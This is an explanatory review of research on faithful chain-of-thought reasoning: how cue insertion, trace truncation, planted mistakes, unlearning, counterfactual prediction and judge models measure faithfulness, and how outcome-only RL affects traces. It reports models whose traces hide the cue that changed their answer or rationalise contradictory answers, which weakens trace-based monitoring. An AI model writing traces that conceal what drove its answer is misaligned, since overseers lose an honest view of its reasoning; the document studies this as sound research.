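# Training language models to write faithful reasoning traces: methods, measurement and transfer

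## What it means for a written reasoning trace to explain an answer

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. People first used traces to improve answers, since models do better at arithmetic and other multi-step problems when they work step by step. They now also read traces to learn why a model gave its answer, and some use other language models to scan traces for safety problems. These newer uses depend on the trace accurately describing what produced the answer, which it often does not.

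Suppose a model picks option A on a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the question includes an extra line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Its trace argues for B from the facts of the question and doesn't mention the professor. Researchers call such an added line a cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found that the six cues they used for training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on an average of 35% of questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Six other cues changed its answers on 16%. The research note *Inference-Time-Compute* summarizes earlier experiments, which found that models often justify the cued answer after the fact without mentioning the cue.

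Deferring to a professor may be sensible, but the trace in the example is flawed because it gives a reader no way to know that the model deferred. Researchers have tried to train models to avoid this flaw, and several report gains. It is harder to tell whether those gains hold when the cue, task, explanation format or reader differs from those in training.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary predates chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work on explaining language software had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The explanation in the professor example is very plausible but not very faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the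 example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. A persuasive explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

People cannot establish faithfulness by reading traces and rating them. To recognize that an explanation matched the model's workings, a reader would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

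They also argued against all-or-nothing verdicts. An explanation only approximates the model, so a critic can always find some input where the two don't match. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks or kinds of input. Progress on this question has been slow because, as Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a stand-in and on the assumptions behind it.

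### Two directions of fit

Sun describes generating a trace and an answer as two draws from the same model. Given a prompt *x*, the model first samples a trace *r* from p(*r* | *x*), then an answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). Because the answer is conditioned on the prompt as well as the trace, the model can still use information in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, whatever the trace contains. The answer therefore need not depend on the written steps.

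A trace and its answer can therefore fail to fit each other in two directions. The first is from trace to answer, where the answer should follow from the steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a failure of this kind, in which the model works through a school maths problem and then answers "0", a number that appears nowhere in the working. An answer can also follow logically from the trace without depending on it causally. A reader may be able to derive the answer from the steps even though the model would have given the same answer with the trace cut short or altered.

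In the other direction, a trace has implications for how the model answers other questions. If the trace gives a compound's boiling point as the reason for choosing B, the model should still choose B when the professor's line is removed, and should reconsider when the boiling point changes. If the model answers such altered questions as the trace implies, a reader can use the trace to predict those answers, a property Hase and Potts call counterfactual simulatability.

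A trace can pass either test and fail the other. In the professor example, the trace argues for B and the model answers B, so the answer follows from the trace. Without the professor in the prompt, though, the model returns to A, even though every fact in the argument is unchanged. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern without a planted cue in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued coherently for "Yes" both times. Each answer agrees with its own trace, but the two answers contradict each other, so at least one trace is a poor guide to what the model does when the question is reversed.

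In the reverse case, a trace might read, in full, "I cannot settle this from the facts, so I will go with the professor", followed by the answer B. This trace may predict the model's behaviour very well, in that the model answers C when the prompt is changed so that the professor endorses C. But the trace never states which option the professor favours, so a reader could not derive B from it without going back to the prompt.

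### What training asks of the trace

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the text it should write. Here, each example is a question with a trace and an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) given the question and the tokens before it; formally, it minimises −log P(trace and answer | question). The model learns to write traces like those in the examples, but this does not ensure that it uses them to reach its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg made this point about systems that learn to explain from human-written explanations, which mainly learn to be plausible and are not guaranteed to be faithful. A model fine-tuned on confessions such as "I followed the professor" could learn to write that sentence whenever a professor appears in the question, whether or not the professor influenced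 its answer.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model writes its own responses, a scorer marks them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is an automatic check on the result, such as a comparison with the known solution of a maths problem or a set of test cases for a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name and a simple rule that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known application, in which DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The developers chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such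 graders in large training runs. The format reward therefore checked only that the reasoning was in the right place.

A score still has to become a change in the model, and many projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for that step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to the established algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional "critic" model to estimate how good a response to expect. GRPO gets its estimate by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the advantage

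*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule limits the incentive for large changes in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the model.

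Suppose the professor is back in the prompt and B is correct. One sampled response openly credits the professor, while another defers to the professor but gives an invented argument. Both end in B, so both receive a reward of 1 and the same advantage, which applies to the whole response, including the trace. If B is wrong, both are penalised equally, even though one was candid. Rewarding only the answer therefore puts no direct demand on the trace, and the model gets no extra reward for accurately reporting where its answer came from. The reward can still affect the trace indirectly, since steps that actually help the model reach correct answers will tend to appear in rewarded responses and become more common. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that verifiable rewards, even where a check exists, usually capture only a narrow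 notion of quality.

### Early attempts to bind trace and answer

In Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues, the language model translates a question into a chain of plain-English comments and code, and a deterministic program, rather than the model, runs the code to get the answer. For a question about three parked cars and two arrivals, the comments list the subquestions (how many cars at the start, how many arrive, how many in total), the code assigns the numbers and adds them, and a Python interpreter returns 5. For a question about family relationships, the code records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, and a small rule engine infers that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

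This design guarantees that the answer follows from the trace. It also improved accuracy in most cases. With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.3%. When the researchers removed the interpreter and let the model state the result itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend more on knowledge than on calculation, the method scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary chain of thought.

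The guarantee covers only the code. In the main experiments, nothing forced the English comments, the part most readers would look at, to agree with the code beneath them. Running a program also doesn't reveal why the model wrote it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque. A professor's opinion could bias the translation, and the interpreter would then compute B without error. The content can also be false. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model reached the correct answer, "True", by claiming that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Later work in this line has the same weakness. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) has a language model translate problems for a logic solver, and adds a way to relax the logical constraints partly because the model makes translation mistakes.

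*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests factored decomposition, in which the language model does the reasoning itself but with restricted context. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions, one for each band's founding date. It answers each in a fresh context that excludes the original question and the rest of the prompt. It then receives the subquestions with their answers, 1996 and 2004, and gives a final answer. A user's hint about the right option cannot easily influence the answers to the subquestions, because the model answers them without the hint in its context. The paper compares this method with one in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text, with the whole prompt in its context.

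| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake planted in the trace | Fall in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

In the middle row, writing the reasoning as subquestions made the answer depend far more on the trace, yet the model followed the user's suggestion more often than before, and the researchers never saw it acknowledge the suggestion. One direction of fit improved without the other. Only isolating the subquestions reduced the suggestion's influence, and some remained, perhaps because the full question returns at the last step. The evidence is also narrow, covering one model and 1,200 questions from four datasets, and accuracy fell by about four points. All the results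 came from prompting, with no change to the model. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of this and a companion paper, named training for faithful explanations as a promising next step.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) trained models to rely on their traces. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they replaced its trace with one that supported a different answer. In one example, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The correct trace describes Poseidon as a Greek god of the sea and Vulcan as a Roman god of fire. The substitute compares Poseidon with Neptune instead, which supports "yes". A model that relies on its trace should then answer "yes".

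FRODO trains two small models. One learns to write traces, first by supervised fine-tuning and then from pairs that rank a correct trace above an altered or irrelevant one. The other learns to answer, and its training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the correct answer given the correct trace. The second raises the probability of the *wrong* answer given the altered trace, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising a link from question to answer. The third widens the gap between the correct answer's score under the correct trace and its score under the altered one.

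Substituting altered traces on StrategyQA lowered the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter FRODO model by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 points for a model with ordinary fine-tuning on traces. A larger fall means the model relies more on the trace. On QuaRel, which contains questions about qualitative relationships, the two falls differed by only two points. When tested on a dataset absent from training, FRODO was slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, at 69.4% against 67.6% in one case and 56.2% against 53.2% in another. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the stronger reliance on the trace also carried over.

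FRODO trained the step from trace to answer and tested it with the same kind of altered trace that it trained on. None of its losses rewards the model for stating in the trace what influenced it, so a model could follow its trace exactly even if a cue had influenced what it wrote there. Paul and colleagues caution that their measure does not capture the model's real internal reasoning. According to Sun, later training methods have strengthened the causal role of the trace, rewarded traces that let a reader predict the model's behaviour, or drawn their training signal from altered inputs and traces. Each method optimises its own proxy for faithfulness, and Sun warns that a gain on one may not appear on another.

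## How faithfulness, robustness and usefulness are measured

Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so they test faithfulness by changing something and measuring how the model responds. They add a cue to the prompt, cut or corrupt the trace, erase a fact from the model, or reverse the question. In other tests, a second model reads the trace, either to predict the first model's behaviour or to grade its reasoning. Each test detects one kind of mismatch between the trace and how the model reached its answer, and a model with unfaithful traces can pass any of them.

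### Adding a cue to the prompt

Cue insertion generalises the professor example. Researchers put each question to the model with and without a cue, then check whether the trace mentions the cue's influence in cases where it moved the answer to the option it favours. Turpin and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) recounts that they planted biasing features in prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the features changed the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits using it. In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D without a hint and C when researchers added one disguised as metadata, but its trace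 did not mention the metadata.

Passing a planted-cue test shows that the trace mentioned that cue on that question. The rest of the trace may be wrong, and it may omit influences that nobody planted. A model that has learned to mention cues whether or not they affected its answer will also pass.

A good score therefore has to count false confessions as well. Suppose a monitor reads each trace and flags those that point to cue influence. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it flags by mistake. Hase and Potts combine the two in a geometric mean, the G-mean:

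G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)).

A monitor with 12% recall and a 3% false alarm rate has a G-mean of √(0.12 × 0.97), or about 0.34. If recall rises to 87% and the false alarm rate stays at 3%, the G-mean is √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 0.92. Much of this difference would not show up in plain accuracy when cues seldom work. If a cue changes 16% of answers, the monitor with 12% recall is right about 83% of the time, while a monitor that never flags anything is right 84% of the time. A monitor that flags nothing or everything has a G-mean of zero. A G-mean of 0.71 can mean 50% recall with no false alarms or 71% recall with a 29% false alarm rate, so the score doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes.

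Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The same search backed by a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found one in 69.7%. For sycophancy hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. The panel method looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model mentions the professor's view, sets it aside and then reaches the same answer by other reasoning, its trace could meet the panel's standard but fail Claude's.

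Even the ranking of models changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the panel method and 74.8% under Claude. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 39% for the same model family, from a study with different prompts and a different classifier. Figures from separate papers are therefore poor evidence that one training method beats another. Comparing a model before and after training is safer, if the classifier stays the same. Young's data also contain only influenced answers, so they give no false-alarm rate, and a model that acknowledged an influence in every answer would score 100%.

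### Ignoring a cue versus admitting its influence

Training can improve a model's behaviour around cues by teaching it either to ignore them or to admit following them. In a hypothetical example comparing the two, a cue changes the model's answers to 350 of 1,000 questions before training.

| Model | Answers the cue changes | Changes the trace admits | Recall | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
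| Before training | 350 | 42 | 12% | 308 |
| Trained to ignore the cue | 20 | 2 | 10% | 18 |
| Trained to admit its influence | 350 | 305 | 87% | 45 |

The model that ignores the cue is far more robust and has the fewest silent changes, but on the 20 questions where the cue still works, its traces disclose the influence no more often than before. The cue changes the answers of the model that discloses the influence as often as before, but a reader can now tell when the cue mattered. Hase and Potts aim for this second result and take no position on whether a model should defer to professors. Counting silent changes across all questions makes the first model's gain in robustness look like a gain in faithfulness.

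The test also has fewer and fewer cases to measure as models stop being swayed by cues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem and argue that tests based on reasoning errors share it. They note that Anthropic acknowledged in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

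### Cutting the trace short or planting a mistake

Cue tests provide little evidence of whether the model uses its written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the trace. In early answering, they cut a trace after each sentence, including before the first, and had the model answer from what was left. They recorded how often it gave the same answer as with the whole trace. If the model has already settled on its answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not help produce it.

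Suppose a set of four-sentence traces gives these results:

| Share of trace shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap to 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between the middle row, drawn as a line, and the 100% mark. A higher AOC means the answer depends more on the trace. Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, so the AOC is 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.30. If the model had given its final answer 96% of the time with no trace, and a little more often with each sentence, the AOC would have been about 0.02.

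In their other main test, a language model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there and answers. In one example, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, which makes 7.2% of everyone. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered step, because it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

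Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, four of which appear here:

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, planted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
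| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much a model relies on its traces is evidently different from how much it benefits from them. On LogiQA, the model relied heavily on its traces but gained only about one point of accuracy from them. Replacing whole traces with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why traces help.

As with FRODO, a model can score well on this test without mentioning a cue that influenced what it wrote. A planted mistake can also mislead researchers, because the model may follow the false sentence instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

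Low scores are harder to interpret. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), which trains models with an attention-based measure, treats the trace's influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a trace written after the model has settled on an answer could still describe its reasons correctly. That seems right if faithfulness means an accurate report. On an easy science question, a model may know the answer at once and then truthfully write down the fact that settled it. Researchers who train with RLVR have built other scores from truncation and automatic verifiers, and these should be interpreted with the same care.

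### Erasing a step from the model's weights

A model may still recall a fact that has been deleted from its trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They split a trace into sentences and, for one sentence at a time, briefly train the model to assign a lower probability to its content words. The altered model then answers the question without writing a trace. They count the trace as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer.

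The method needs controls because general damage to the model might also change its answer. The researchers checked that the target sentence had become less likely, that answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and that accuracy on MMLU did not fall. Across four small models and four datasets, at least 94.8% of the other answers stayed the same on average, and MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Between 22% and 71% of traces counted as faithful, depending on the model and dataset.

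A changed answer is good evidence that the model was using the erased fact. It is weaker evidence that the whole trace is faithful, because the trace may name one real reason and omit the professor. The erasure may also affect related facts, which is a risk on the sports questions because many of them rely on the same knowledge. An unchanged answer could mean that the trace was unfaithful, that the erasure failed, or that the model had a second valid route to the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound.

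The test also excludes every question on which the model answers differently with and without a trace, because only matching answers give grounds to assume that it reasoned the same way both times. The excluded questions are the ones where writing the trace made the most difference. The researchers used only questions in ordinary language, because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic.

### Predicting the model's other answers

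Counterfactual simulatability uses the trace as a reader would, to work out what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues turned it into a score that does not depend on tricking the model. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicts the answer to the other case. It does this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

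NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 0.30. A negative value means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had positive average scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Most of the results concern explanations written for users, but the results for reasoning traces supported the same conclusion. Despite these averages, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in the ten models for which the paper lists the rate. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to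 swerve and kill the men, which contradicted that principle.

An explanation can raise the NSG without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it, because any sensible account of the same answer might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but its small size also means that explanations from other models provided most of the measured benefit.

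The choice of altered question also matters. If a model says that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, a question comparing the pea with a dollar bill mostly tests whether the predictor can guess what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by staying close to real records. Hase and Potts create counterfactuals by removing a cue from the prompt or by having a language model write a related question, for instance with "most" changed to "least" or with new entities. They keep the related questions on which the tested model and the predictor disagree about the correct answer, so that the predictor cannot succeed by giving its own answer.

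### Reversing the question

Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed-question test used 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, and drew ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No" across the whole group of questions the pair belonged to, and the model was less accurate on the question where this leaning gave the wrong answer. These conditions are meant to separate systematic bias from ordinary mistakes.

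The share of question pairs with unfaithful reasoning ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no. When the question was reversed, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning between continents.

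Consistent answers don't guarantee faithful traces, because a model that has learned both locations will give consistent answers whatever its trace says. A model can also lower its measured unfaithfulness rate by declining to answer. With the short thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one non-committal response on 27.1% of questions. With a longer budget, that share fell to 6.5% and the unfaithfulness rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25%.

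The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the failures. Changing the wording might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then actually produce the answer. In that case the trace would be inconsistent without being a rationalisation. They did find signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation, but they call the causal evidence preliminary.

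### Asking a judge to grade the reasoning

Having a language model read a trace and grade it takes fewer resources. A coverage rating measures how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the trace, and a legibility rating measures how easily a reader can follow it. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether such judges can reliably assess coverage and the logic of individual steps. They took 450 solutions to competition maths problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and damaged them in known ways.

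The logic test replaced one step near the middle of a trace with a plausible rewrite that does not follow from the steps before it. Judges saw either the trace up to and including that step or the whole trace. The same judges graded unaltered versions of the traces, which gives false-alarm rates and makes it possible to calculate a G-mean for each setting.

| Judge | Single step: recall / false alarms / G-mean | Whole trace: recall / false alarms / G-mean | Names the exact step |
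|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% / 11.4% / 0.86 | 89.3% / 54.9% / 0.63 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% / 29.6% / 0.82 | 88.4% / 49.3% / 0.67 | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% / 10.4% / 0.91 | 94.2% / 40.4% / 0.75 | 68.0% |

When given whole traces, the judges caught most errors but also reported errors in 40% to 55% of sound solutions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest recall on single steps but the lowest G-mean. The errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with more prose and fewer symbols, which is a concern for subjects less formal than mathematics.

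The judges did worse on coverage. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.17. Their scores correlated only weakly with the reference ordering, at 0.33 at best. The reference is questionable too, because GPT-4.1 produced it with the deleted steps in view and was also one of the judges. All three judges date from 2025 and used a single prompt per task, so newer models or better prompts may do better.

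Ratings of coverage, logic and legibility are better suited to checking whether a trace supports its answer than to finding out where the answer came from. Even perfect ratings would not measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the trace that argues for B from the facts and leaves out the professor could earn full marks on all three.

### How far the tests agree

Different scores for the same intervention agree well. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three scores for the same changes to a trace had pairwise correlations of at least 0.67. Lanham and colleagues also found that early answering and planted mistakes ranked their eight tasks in nearly the same order.

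Agreement between faithfulness measures weakens when they use different interventions. Tutek and colleagues tested the same models with planted mistakes and with their own erasure method. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school science questions, 64% of traces were faithful by the erasure test and 31% by the planted-mistakes test. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, the figures were 22% and 50%, so neither method is consistently stricter. They also asked people to rate how strongly each step supported the answer, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step.

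Measurements inside the model show a similar gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a trace. They then suppressed the shared features to see whether the answer became less probable. Suppression had an above-average effect in 54% of cases with above-average overlap, compared with about 50% by chance, so overlap barely predicted how much the shared features influenced the answer.

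These disagreements support Sun's warning about proxies and strengthen the case for reporting several tests, especially if the model was trained on one of them.

### Task utility and robustness

Task utility is usually measured as accuracy on questions without cues, before and after training. Researchers often also measure accuracy on questions with a misleading cue, which falls when the model follows the cue. Neither can substitute for a measure of faithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful. The labels rest on visible signs such as skipped steps, so they cannot establish what happened inside the models, but they show that correct answers and sound-looking reasoning are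 only loosely related.

Robustness can refer to the answer or to the measurement. Researchers usually measure the robustness of answers as the share that change when they add a cue or reword the prompt. They check the robustness of a measurement by repeating the test with new random samples, prompts or predictors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not enough, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, because the model does not always give that answer. The model's actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%. When Arcuschin and colleagues drew many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithfulness, about 76% of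 the pairs they had classed as unfaithful still met their conditions.

### Kinds of transfer

A training gain is most meaningful when it persists under changed conditions. Seven changes matter here, and a study may test only one of them.

| What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|
| Cue | Train on a professor's opinion, test on a leaked answer key |
| Dataset | Train on one collection of exam questions, test on another |
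| Task | Train on multiple-choice science, test on legal or ethical judgement |
| Explanation format | Train on step-by-step traces, test on lists of the words that mattered most |
| Kind of counterfactual | Train on removing a cue, test on questions about different entities |
| Reader | Train with one model as predictor or judge, test with another |
| Further training | Train for faithful traces, then for something else, and test again |

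Hase and Potts include the first kind in their design by holding out six cues for testing. Before training, these cues changed far fewer answers than the training cues did, so the trained model's score on them is best compared with the untrained model's score on the same cues, rather than with the trained model's score on the training cues.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposed training a model on one type of explanation and testing it on others. The model would be trained to give faithful counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the answer to change. Researchers would then check whether it had also improved at naming the important words, or at blanking out the words its answer depends on. Improvement on these tasks would suggest a general ability to explain itself. That ability might extend to free-form explanations,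 which are harder to check.

A model trained against one predictor may learn phrases that happen to shift that predictor's output, which raises the score without making the traces more informative to other readers. Testing with a new reader guards against this. Testing after further training matters because developers often keep training a model for other purposes, with rewards that may ignore the trace.

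## Training for correct answers alone: forty reasoning tasks

Many developers already train models with RLVR, which rewards only the final answer, so researchers who want better traces first need to know how RLVR affects them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this on 40 tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used one score for how much the model's answer depends on its trace and another for whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone.

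### Two scores for a trace

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a finer-grained form of early answering. It tracks the probability of the answer as the trace gets longer, where early answering checks only whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes a trace of *n* tokens and then gives the answer *y*. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of *y* when the model sees the question and only the first *k* tokens of the trace. Then

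CIR = (1/*n*) × [JS(*p*₁, *p*ₙ) + JS(*p*₂, *p*ₙ) + … + JS(*p*ₙ, *p*ₙ)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. In this case

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2, where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

One of the training questions asks for *a* in 91*a* + 101 = 2103. A three-step trace might subtract 101 from both sides, state that 91*a* = 2002, and divide by 91 to get 22. Treating each step as one unit, with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 2, the calculation runs as follows:

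| Trace shown | Probability of answering 22 | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.397 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 0 |

CIR is (0.397 + 0.147 + 0)/3, or about 0.18. If the probabilities had been 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90, CIR would have been below 0.001, because the probability of 22 would have barely changed after the first step. The last term is always zero, but this has little effect on the average in a trace of several hundred tokens. The base of the logarithm matters more, and the paper doesn't state it. With natural logarithms the first trace would score 0.13, which is below the 0.15 threshold that Yu and colleagues later use for low scores.

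Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) needs a second model, the verifier. The researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. The verifier, gpt-4o-mini from OpenAI, then follows the remaining trace to an answer twice, once with the question in view and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers are the same, and 0 otherwise.

With "22" deleted from the trace above, a verifier can still divide 2002 by 91, so the trace would score 1. A trace that only proposed to isolate *a* would probably score 0, since the verifier could solve the equation only if it also saw the question. Yu and colleagues call the score permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Taken literally, the rule also awards 1 if the verifier finds no answer both with and without the question.

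As with the earlier tests of reliance on the trace, neither score detects a cue that shaped what the trace argues.

### What happened on the forty tasks

The tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic graders. They include geometry, ciphers, small sudokus, word sorting and operations on grids of numbers. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, started with middling accuracy, which left room for improvement. They also trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B. All four models could follow instructions but had not yet been trained with RLVR. For each task, the researchers trained on 20,000 examples using GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

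For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short barely changed the probability of the answer on those tasks. Tasks that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards (rank correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). Training seems to have reinforced useful traces on tasks where the model already wrote them, and seldom produced them on tasks where it didn't.

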